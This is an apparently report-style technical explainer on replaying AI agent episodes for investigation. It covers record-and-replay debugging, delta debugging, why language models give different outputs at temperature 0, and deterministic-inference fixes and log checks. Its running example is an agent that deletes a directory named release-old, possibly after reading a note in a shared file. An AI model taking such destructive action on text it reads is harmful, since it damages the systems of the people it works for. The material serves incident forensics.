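Investigators who edit a result in the history have to cut off the history immediately after it. Otherwise, Temporal can return old replies that were based on the unedited result. It reports an error if the code requests a different type of activity from the next one in the history, but it doesn't compare the details of the request. Suppose investigators remove the note from the stored result for "read the shared file" and leave the rest of the history alone. The agent's code next requests a model call, which matches the next activity in the history, so Temporal returns the old reply, which the model generated with the note in its input. The agent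 deletes release-old again, and the investigators might conclude that the note made no difference.

### Settling for the same outcome

rr aims for *exact replay*, in which everything comes out bit for bit as it did before. Some systems aim lower because recording is then cheaper. ODR, which stands for output-deterministic replay, only has to reproduce what the program printed or sent. If two threads added 4 and 6 to a total and the program printed 10, a replay in which they add 3 and 7 is good enough. O'Callahan and colleagues note that ODR is cheap when recording but can be extremely expensive in replay, and that the program may go through different states on the way. PRES, another system from the same period, records a rough outline of events and tries different schedules until the same bug appears.

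People investigating agents can usually settle for less than exact replay too. In *distributional replay*, they compare only how often a copy deletes release-old over many re-runs, regardless of how it words its reasoning. As with ODR, a re-run can reach the same outcome in a different way. A copy that deletes the directory for a new reason still counts, so a matching rate doesn't show that the copies reasoned as the original agent did.

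### When someone changes the program

The tools described so far repeat what happened, and a change to the program or its input can leave them without a recorded input to feed back. Input from outside is often a response to something the program did, so xₜ = G(sₜ), where G stands for the outside world. The log holds responses only for the states that occurred. After an edit, the program is in some other state s′ₜ, where it may open a file that it never opened before, and the log contains no G(s′ₜ).

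One solution is to rule out such changes. *Replay Debugging* (Honarmand and Torrellas, 2014) lets developers add code that reads and prints a program's values but doesn't alter them. The compiler keeps the added code in a separate file, so the original program stays identical and the recording still matches it. Developers can inspect a run this way, but they can't make the kind of edit that a counterfactual test needs.

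Viennot, Nair and Nieh (2013), in *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation*, describe Dora, a system that replays a recording on a modified version of the program. When the program does something that doesn't match the next event in the log, Dora can either treat the action as an addition, run it live and then return to the log, or assume that the change removed some logged events and skip to a later one that matches. It scores each possible path at −3 for every match and +1 for every addition or deletion, and follows the path with the lowest total.

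In a small example, the original program printed the time on the screen and the modified one wrote it to a file. Dora matched 88 events, added five and deleted two, for a score of

88 × (−3) + 5 + 2 = −257

The modified program received the clock reading from the original run, as a developer would want.

Dora can make up reasonable responses to some new requests. If the program asks for the time at a point where the recorded run didn't, Dora returns a time that fits between the recorded ones. If the program tries to read more from a network connection than the log contains, Dora reports that the data has ended. The program can then continue, but nobody knows what the machine at the other end would have sent.

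Sometimes the log runs out before the program finishes, for example when the original program crashed and the repaired one does not. Dora then lets the program "go live" and continue normally. It can do this because it carries out system calls during the replay, so the program's files are open when the recording ends. rr skips these calls, so a program in an rr replay has no open files to continue with. Agents have the same problem, since restoring an agent's context doesn't restore its server.

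Viennot and colleagues tested Dora on 32 changes to nine programs, and it found good replays. Some changes involved thousands of lines of code, but most barely affected what the programs did. The researchers also describe a case that Dora can't handle well, in which an attacker adds an entry to a database and a repaired version of the software blocks the attack. Without that entry, every later entry gets a different identification number, so the numbers no longer match the log.

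Removing a note can change an agent's behaviour just as much, so counterfactual replay does not fit the rest of the old log to the new run.

### Finding the part that matters

Replaying a failure lets developers examine it, but they still have to find its cause. *Delta debugging*, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, automates some of that work by running a program repeatedly with parts of its input removed. It can reduce a web page that crashes a browser to the few lines responsible, or a long list of code changes to the ones that broke a test.

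Suppose a program crashes on an eight-line file, but only if both line 3 and line 6 are present. A simplified version of the method tests each half of the file, then removes smaller and smaller pieces, always continuing from the shortest file that still causes the crash.

| Lines kept | Crash? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Try the other half |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | Go back to all eight lines and remove two at a time |
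| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Restore 5 and 6 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8, then remove one line at a time |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Restore 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 |
| 3 | No | Restore 6 |
| 6 | No | Stop, with 3 and 6 left |

This took ten tests, although there are 255 ways to remove at least one of the eight lines. The result is *1-minimal*, which means removing any one of the remaining lines stops the crash.

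Delta debugging could also search eight notes in a shared file for the ones that lead an agent to delete a directory. But it finds only one small set that is enough to cause the failure, and there may be other such sets. If line 3 and line 6 could each cause the crash alone, it would keep one and discard the other. Likewise, if either of two notes could lead the agent to delete the directory, it would find only one of them.

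Delta debugging also works best when repeating a test always gives the same result. An agent that deletes the directory in 12 of 20 runs doesn't meet that condition, so each test has to be a batch of runs. Ten tests of 20 runs each would take only 200 runs, but one unlucky batch could lead the search to discard a note that contributed to the deletion.

### Where the model fits in

An agent combines an ordinary program with a model that usually runs on another company's computers. The simplest recording boundary goes around the program and leaves the model, the tools and the clock outside. The model's replies are then recorded as inputs, just as rr saves the data a program reads from a file. Investigators can use the recorded replies up to the edit and make live calls after it.

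| What crosses the boundary | In the prefix | In the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's replies | From the log | From live calls to the same model |
| Tool results | From the log | From live tools on a restored server, because stored results may no longer fit |
| Other agents' notes | From the log | As recorded, without the removed note, or written afresh if the whole fleet runs again |
| Clock readings | From the log | New readings that carry on from the original time |

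The log can serve as the prefix even if the model would reply differently today, because the program only has to receive the recorded replies.

rr can repeat a run exactly because the part it reruns is deterministic. When an agent deletes a directory, that choice comes from the model, which this kind of replay does not rerun. Replaying the model's recorded reply only repeats the choice, while calling the model again may produce a different one even if nothing was edited. To test the choice and still get exact repeats, investigators would need to include the model in the rerun and control everything that affects its calculations.

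## Why does the same model give different answers to the same context?

A language model can give different answers to the same context for two reasons. The software may deliberately choose tokens at random, or the model's calculations may differ slightly between runs. Temperature 0 removes the random choice but not the differences in calculation. When a service returns different outputs for the same context and settings, its inference is *nondeterministic*.

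### With and without random choice

Most deployed agents sample their tokens. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), most providers use a default temperature of 1, so some variation between runs is normal.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software bugs. At temperature 0, one agent built on Qwen3-32B fixed 19.8% of the bugs in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Across all the agents, success rates varied at least as much at temperature 0 as with sampling. Temperature 0 mainly kept runs identical for longer. For one agent, the median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56.

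Temperature 0 can also change how well an agent works. One agent fixed 31.4% of the bugs at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. If the original episode ran at temperature 1, a replay at temperature 0 would test an agent that behaves noticeably differently.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits and records where the decimal point goes. Anything beyond those digits gets rounded off. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

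(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, 1,004 rounds down to 1,000, and the same thing happens after adding the second 4. In the second line, adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. The same numbers give different answers because the order of addition is different.

Real formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 if they aren't. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

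A model multiplies matrices for every token, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. If the software adds those products in a different order, the scores for the next token can change slightly.

### Other people's requests

A common explanation for why the order could change between two identical requests is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it.

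In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He argued that adding results in order of arrival is not the main cause. GPU programs can do this, but the ones that models normally use to generate text don't. They compute each sum on a single core, or split it between cores and combine the parts in a fixed order. He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

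The *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, changes between runs. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to handle whole sums. When it is small, that approach would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add the partial results at the end. The software can therefore group the same numbers from a request differently depending on the size of the batch.

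The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. If the server received the same requests again in the same batches, it would return the same answers. But a customer controls only one request and can't see the others, so to the customer the answers vary unpredictably. The server lacks *batch invariance*, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

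Thinking Machines tested how much this matters by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". The most common complete text appeared only 78 times, so the larger group must have split again many times. When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant calculations instead, all 1,000 texts were the same.

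Another experiment supports the claim that the calculations repeat under fixed conditions. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers ran 80 agent episodes twice in each of ten configurations. They sent requests one at a time, at temperature 0, and made the server recalculate everything for each request. All 277,280 tokens matched, as did their reported probabilities. If cores finishing in a random order were changing the sums, some of those probabilities should have differed.

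For the seven servers, the time of day could therefore affect a replay. The original agents may have run during a busy hour, while the investigators might re-run them at night, when batches are smaller.

### Near-ties

Rounding differences are tiny and usually leave the same token with the highest score, but they can change which token ranks first when the top scores are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the top two candidates were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

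The softmax formula explains why near-ties are so sensitive. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the gap g between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

A small change Δg in the gap changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)Δg. If rounding changes the gap by 0.05, a probability of 50% moves by about 1.25 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only about 0.05 points.

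In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four models by running each question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions and recording the probabilities of the top ten candidate tokens. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more. The amount of variation was similar across the four models, and size had little effect in tests on versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

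Small shifts in probability can also change sampled text. In the customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, a random draw of 0.633 makes the agent look up the order. If rounding lowers the boundary from 0.637 to 0.630, the same draw makes the agent escalate the case.

### Different hardware and number formats

To measure how much the hardware matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. For answer length, the standard deviation is averaged over the problems.

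| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives them many more chances to reach a near-tie. The differences in accuracy look large partly because there are only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, even though its text differed between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems. In FP32, the text differed on 2.2% of them.

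It isn't clear whether larger batches increase or reduce variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues saw more with large ones, but they measured slightly different things. Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues used one GPU and changed the other questions in the batch.

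Large models are often spread over several GPUs, and the number of GPUs can affect the output. For some calculations, each GPU adds up its share of a sum and the GPUs then combine their totals, so using four GPUs instead of two changes how the numbers are grouped. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran the same maths problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs each time. Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied by more than 4%. Batch-invariant calculations on each GPU don't solve this, because the GPUs still have to combine their totals. Zhang and colleagues add that GPUs often do this in an unpredictable order, so the explanation that He rejected for a single GPU may still apply to communication between several.

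### Saved calculations and compressed weights

Most servers save their calculations for the start of a context and reuse them when the next request begins the same way, as an agent's requests normally do. This is called *prefix caching*, and it should not change the answer.

In practice, the same model does give different answers to the same context, probably because of how servers process text. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes the tokens of an incoming prompt in parallel but generates new tokens one at a time. The cache therefore holds calculations that the server made one token at a time while the agent was writing. Without the cache, the server recalculates those tokens in large groups, which can change the order of addition.

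*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect of turning the cache on in 80 tool-using episodes, at temperature 0 and with one request at a time. For Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights, it changed what the agent did or wrote in 37.4% of episodes. With weights compressed to about four bits each, the figure was 82.5%. People often use this kind of compression, called *quantisation*, to run models on smaller machines.

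The researchers also recorded how close the two highest scores were at each token, up to the first difference in each episode. These are the results for the four-bit model.

| Gap between the top two scores | Tokens with this gap | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
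| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Nearly nine in ten tokens had a gap above 3, and none of those changed. Only 65 of about 9,000 tokens changed, but they were spread over 65 of the 80 episodes.

Quantisation made the numerical differences larger, so they could overturn wider gaps, but it hardly affected the number of near-ties. The researchers checked this by converting the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values but used the ordinary 16-bit calculations. The cache then changed only 33.4% of episodes, so most of the extra variation came from the way the software calculates with compressed weights.

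Caching is a particular problem for replay. The original agent builds up its cache step by step, but investigators who restore the agent at step 14 may start with an empty cache. The server would then recalculate the whole prefix differently, even if the investigators had edited nothing.

The model's answer can depend on the server's earlier requests as well. One of the programs in the study, llama.cpp, also stores whole conversations by default and reuses whichever is most similar to the new request. When the researchers repeated 80 episodes, 31 changed with this store on and only one changed with it off. When they restored the cache to a known state before each test, repeated runs matched exactly.

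### Attention, experts and drafted tokens

Models use an operation called *attention* to combine information from earlier tokens. In a long context, this involves long sums, which the software may split between cores. FlashInfer, a widely used attention program, sizes the pieces to keep all the cores busy, so the split can change with the server's load.

Changing the program that computes attention often changes a model's output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched from FlashAttention to FlashInfer and compared the answers to 256 maths questions at temperature 0. The text changed on 52–55% of the questions for Qwen3-8B, 43% for a Mistral model and 39% for a Llama model. Re-running Qwen3-8B with the same program changed the text on less than 1% of the questions.

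Many large models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest. If two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can also send the token to a different expert, and this may change the result much more than the rounding itself did.

*Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) reports direct evidence of such switches. When the model Moonlight processed prompts in a batch instead of alone, it chose the same set of experts 94% of the time, counting each token at each layer separately. The remaining cases were near-ties. Two ways of processing a single prompt alone also agreed only 94.9% of the time, so batching was not the only possible trigger.

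It is less clear how much these switches affect the final text. Verma sent one prompt in five different batch arrangements and repeated the test five times. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 different texts on average, while Qwen3-8B, which has no experts, always gave the same one. But Qwen3-14B, which also has no experts, gave two different texts, as many as a mixture-of-experts model from the same family. Verma did not record which experts the models used, so the role of the experts in these results is an inference.

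Some designs would deliberately make a model's computation depend on other users' requests. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes saving time by choosing some of a token's experts according to which ones the rest of the batch is already using. The content of those requests could then change an answer even if the arithmetic were exact.

In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. At temperature 0 and with exact arithmetic, this gives the same text as generating one token at a time. But checking several tokens at once may change the order of addition, much as recalculating a cached prefix does. This is inferred from how caching behaves rather than measured.

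### When the model or its input has changed

Two requests that look identical to the user may reach the model as different text. The serving software uses a *chat template* to turn a list of messages into a single text, adding markers and sometimes default instructions. If the company changes the template, the same messages produce a different context. Verma cites a survey that ran one model on five serving programs and found that its accuracy on maths questions varied by 16.6 points. The causes included different default settings as well as rounding.

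The company may also replace the model behind a name or start serving a compressed version, in which case a later replay would test a different model. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among the things a seed cannot hold fixed on a managed service. The effect could be large. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, rounding the weights to four bits and then running them with ordinary 16-bit calculations changed 77 of 80 episodes.

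Outsiders usually can't tell which of these causes is at work. Nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. For provider-controlled services, the variation is well documented, but its causes are mostly inferred. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, also saw variation at temperature 0 on Mistral's own service, but they could not see its batches or caches. Thinking Machines argues, based on how serving software generally works, that changing load is the main cause on nearly all services. A provider could check this from its own records.

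### From one token to a different ending

A changed token often makes no practical difference. In one test from *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching changed the text of 45.4% of 500 maths answers, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong.

The consequences can be larger for an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 of an agent trying to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the problem.

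Something similar could easily happen on the seven servers. Suppose the investigators remove the note and one copy's top two next tokens, "Remove" and "Check", are almost tied. A rounding difference could then decide whether the agent picks "Remove" and deletes release-old, or picks "Check", looks up which directories the web server is using, and leaves release-old alone. In the second case, the note would look responsible even though rounding caused the change.

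Long episodes give these differences many chances to appear. If each model call repeats exactly with probability r, and the calls are independent, the chance that all n calls repeat is rⁿ. For a 50-call episode with r = 0.95:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

If each call in a 50-call episode repeats 95% of the time, the whole episode repeats only about 8% of the time. For the episode to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat about 99.9% of the time. In practice, the rate varies between calls, and a short command with an obvious next step is more likely to repeat than a long piece of reasoning.

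*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested agents on pairs of identical prompts at temperature 0. For three models, both runs had the same number of steps and tokens in 46, 32 and 31 pairs out of 60. The paper did not establish the cause of the differences.

Restarting from a midpoint makes an exact replay more likely because fewer calls have to repeat. If the seven-server investigators restart a 50-call episode after the file request at step 14, the probability that all 36 remaining calls repeat is 0.95³⁶, or about 0.16. If the agent originally deleted the directory at step 18, the probability that the four calls through the deletion repeat is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

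## Can a model service be made to repeat itself, and at what cost?

Investigators who run an open-weight model on their own servers can make it repeat itself exactly. Two widely used serving programs have a setting for this, although it slows the model down. Customers of a hosted service have much less control. In either case, investigators can feed the recorded tokens of the prefix back in, so the model doesn't need to reproduce them and generates only the continuation.

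### Adding numbers in a fixed order

The most direct remedy is to make the calculations batch-invariant by fixing the order in which the server adds up a request's numbers. Many calculations treat each number separately and need no change, so Thinking Machines focused on the three operations that add numbers together.

*Normalisation* rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, using the average of their squares. The simplest batch-invariant version always processes each token's whole list on one GPU core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

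In *matrix multiplication*, each core normally computes one rectangular tile of the result, including every sum in full. For small batches, standard software may split the sums or switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines used one configuration for every batch size, which made the multiplications about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's standard library.

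*Attention* is the hardest operation to make repeatable, because its sums get so long that the server often has to split them. Suppose the server always splits them into four pieces. If it processes the 1,000th token alone, the pieces end at tokens 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. In a replay, it may process the same token as part of a block that runs to token 1,200. The pieces then end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, so the sum is grouped differently even though it is still split into four.

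The solution is to fix the size of the pieces. If each piece has 256 tokens, the boundaries fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and only the last piece varies in length.

The server also has to treat cached and new tokens as one sequence. Suppose it works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, but together they fit into four. A replay from step 14 may start with a different part of the context in the cache, so without this precaution the sums could change even with a fixed block size.

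### What the fixed order costs

Thinking Machines got its 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman by making all three operations batch-invariant. To measure the slowdown, it timed 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with the program's default settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed.

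Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic inference slowed SGLang, a free program for running models, by an average of 34.35%. By comparison, Thinking Machines' 42-second result was a slowdown of 61.5%.

Other groups have measured larger slowdowns. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another free serving program, more than doubled the response time of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same mode cut tokens per second by up to 74%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs with larger models on four GPUs. The deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, though the most extreme results came from overloaded servers whose queues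 kept growing.

Even a tenfold slowdown may be acceptable for the investigation itself, since 80 replays are a small job. The slowdown matters more if the company wants to repeat the original episode exactly, because it would have had to run all its agents in deterministic mode from the start. A deterministic replay will match other replays in the same mode, but it may not match an original that ran with ordinary settings.

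Batch-invariant inference could become only slightly slower than standard inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from batch-invariant routines built for the whole model. Detent, a system built by Xin and colleagues, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Many fast routines are already batch-invariant, but the server chooses and configures them based on the batch. Detent finds the few values that carry information about the batch into that choice and fixes them in advance. Llama-3.1-70B had six such values.

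### What investigators can switch on now

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page describes its mode as a beta feature. SGLang's *deterministic inference* page lists which attention programs work with which features. The main options are:

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` | The launch option `--enable-deterministic-inference` |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, some AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs that support Triton | NVIDIA, some AMD and Ascend chips, depending on the attention program |
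| Prefix caching | Passed the tests by Xin and colleagues | Works with FlashAttention 3 and Triton but not with FlashInfer |
| Sampling above temperature 0 | Yes, with a seed | Yes, with a seed |

vLLM's developers have validated the mode on more than 40 models, including large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

Seeded requests can still produce different outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode. When Xin and colleagues added one request with different sampling settings to a batch of seeded requests, the seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling, so investigators should not mix greedy and sampled replays on one SGLang server.

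### Fixing the batch instead

Another approach is to keep the fast routines and control the batches they receive. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, processes each new prompt separately. When it generates text, it pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 requests in their tests. It produced 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But padding wastes computation when there are few real requests. With only one, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64 places, so it suits hundreds of simultaneous replays better than a handful.

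Qi and colleagues' system, BlockLock, gives the protected request a fixed place in a batch of fixed dimensions, while the other requests can change. In vLLM, this increased response time by 5.4–6.9%. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different batch size, and they have not yet tested it on mixture-of-experts models.

Investigators can even repeat an episode that ran with ordinary settings if someone recorded the right details. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified serving software on rented GPUs and got identical bits whenever he held these constant:

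- the GPU model
- the model's weights, in the same number format
- the division of work between GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The batch size is the only item that changes while the server is running, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step. If the server reads some prompts while it generates text for other requests, the record also needs each request's length and whether the server was reading its prompt or generating its text. The other users' words never affected the result in Cankaya's tests, so investigators could fill the rest of the batch with dummy text.

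He found one real exception, a routine for some models with compressed weights that adds partial results in whatever order the cores finish. Recording the batch would not make it repeatable. Xin and colleagues point out another difficulty. Some software scales numbers to fit FP8, an 8-bit format, using one factor for the whole batch. The contents of other requests can then affect the answer, and dummy text in place of those requests would not reproduce it.

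### Checking tokens after generating them

*LLM-42*, from researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, uses a method similar to speculative decoding. The server first generates several tokens, typically 32 to 64, with its ordinary fast routines. It then checks them by running them through the same model together, in a group of fixed size so that numbers are always added in the same order. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them. At the first mismatch, the server keeps the token from the check, discards everything after it and resumes generating. It also replaces the saved calculations with those from the check, so that small differences don't carry over into later tokens.

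More than half of the requests needed no corrections, and in the worst workload the server regenerated about 11% of the tokens. Users can ask for repeatable answers on individual requests, which would let investigators run replays on a busy server with little slowdown for other users. In one test, only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. The server produced 911 tokens per second with LLM-42, 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode, and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability.

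Newer methods may have removed much of that advantage. When Xin and colleagues ran both systems under live traffic, LLM-42's median response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's, even though LLM-42 protected only 2% of requests and Detent protected all of them.

### More precision and more GPUs

Higher-precision arithmetic makes rounding errors smaller without changing the order of addition, so fewer near-ties change outcome. Yuan and colleagues still found a few differing texts with 32-bit arithmetic, and 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones.

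Zhang and colleagues, who showed that batch invariance alone doesn't give the same answer on a different number of GPUs, also designed a remedy. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it arranges every sum as a fixed tree that covers the work within each GPU and between them. For eight numbers, the tree is:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all of this, two can each sum one half and then add their totals, or four can each start with one pair. The additions are grouped the same way in each case, so the rounding is also the same.

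Dividing the model by layers avoids the problem because no sum is split between GPUs. Cankaya gave each GPU complete layers and got identical results on one, two and four GPUs.

Changing the GPU model normally changes the results, because different chips can add and round numbers differently. To avoid this, Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor. The program matched every intermediate value he checked in the main building blocks of a small language model, Qwen3-4B. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

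### What hosted services offer

A customer of a hosted service normally can't choose the routines, the batch or the GPUs, but some services accept a seed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI offered a seed setting in 2024, along with a *system fingerprint*, a code returned with each answer that helps customers notice changes to the service. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output.

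If the fingerprint changes between the original run and the replay, investigators may be testing a different configuration. Even if it stays the same, the batches could have been different, so investigators using a hosted service should expect unedited replays to vary and measure how much they do.

### Feeding the recorded tokens back in

Feeding in the recorded tokens of the first thirteen steps is also quicker than generating them again, because the server can process them all in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that servers often process input text three to five times as fast as they generate text.

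When a recorded prefix is fed back in, its text matches exactly, but the rounding inside the model may still differ, as it does when a server recalculates a context without its cache. This can change which token the model picks in the continuation when two candidates are almost equally likely. Batch-invariant attention prevents these rounding differences. In a test of Detent, Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers to maths problems and fed them back into the model, which gave every recorded token exactly the same probability as before.

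With an open-weight model, investigators can also use these probabilities to check the log. At each position, the model's scores indicate which token it would have produced, given the preceding tokens. If the recorded tokens are consistently implausible, someone may have altered the log, or the replay may be using a different model from the one that generated it.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a precise version of this check for when the seed is known. Most serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. The seed determines the random numbers, so the checker can reproduce them. If r is the recorded token and v is the one the checker would have picked, then the gap between them is

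δ = (zᵥ + T gᵥ) − (zᵣ + T gᵣ)

where z is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. When the tokens match, δ is 0.

In the customer-support example, looking up the order had a score of 2.5 and escalating the case had 1.35. Suppose T is 1 and their random numbers are 0.30 and 1.44. The totals are 2.80 and 2.79, so the checker would look up the order. If the log shows that the agent escalated the case, δ is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the log shows that the agent denied the request, which had a score of −1.0 and a random number of −0.20, the total for that action is −1.20 and δ is 4.00, far too large for rounding to explain.

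In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. A single mismatch is weak evidence that a provider changed something, so they averaged the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, they could almost always tell when a provider had secretly compressed the weights to four bits. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, up to a few thousand for a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same temperature change was hard to detect at all when the original might have run on either of two GPU models.

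Greedy decoding needs no seed. If the agent sampled its tokens and nobody kept the seed, investigators can still check how probable each recorded token was, but many different texts would pass that test.

Some providers could instead supply compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. These can show from very few tokens that a provider used the wrong weights, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that they don't prove the model wrote the text. Someone could write a false log by hand, run it through the model and obtain valid fingerprints.

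### One repeatable answer is still one answer

Suppose the investigators remove the note and run the seven-server agent at temperature 0 in deterministic mode. The agent deletes release-old, and does so again in each of the next 999 runs. The investigators have learned what happens after one particular edit, but the 999 repeats add no information.

The answer that greedy decoding repeats may not be typical. Suppose the agent's next word is "Remove" with probability 40%, "Check" with 35% and "List" with 25%. The agent deletes the directory if it starts with "Remove", but discovers that the directory is in use if it starts with either of the others. Greedy decoding always picks "Remove", so the agent deletes the directory every time. With sampling at temperature 1, it would leave the directory in place in 60% of runs.

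A small rewording can also change the result. If the investigators replace the note with "[entry removed]" instead of a blank line, "Check" might become more likely than "Remove", and the agent would leave the directory in place in every run. Both results would be repeatable, but they would support opposite conclusions about the note.

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference more broadly. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, and that producing only one hides the model's uncertainty. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often failed when the wording or order changed. Rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times, so tests with one fixed answer underestimated the risk. Reasoning methods that compare several attempts also worked less well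 when every attempt was the same.

They distinguish three goals: identical bits, a stable range of outputs, and a stable meaning or outcome. They think developers should normally aim for the last two. Investigators who want to know how often the agent deletes the directory, with and without the note, need roughly the same two things.

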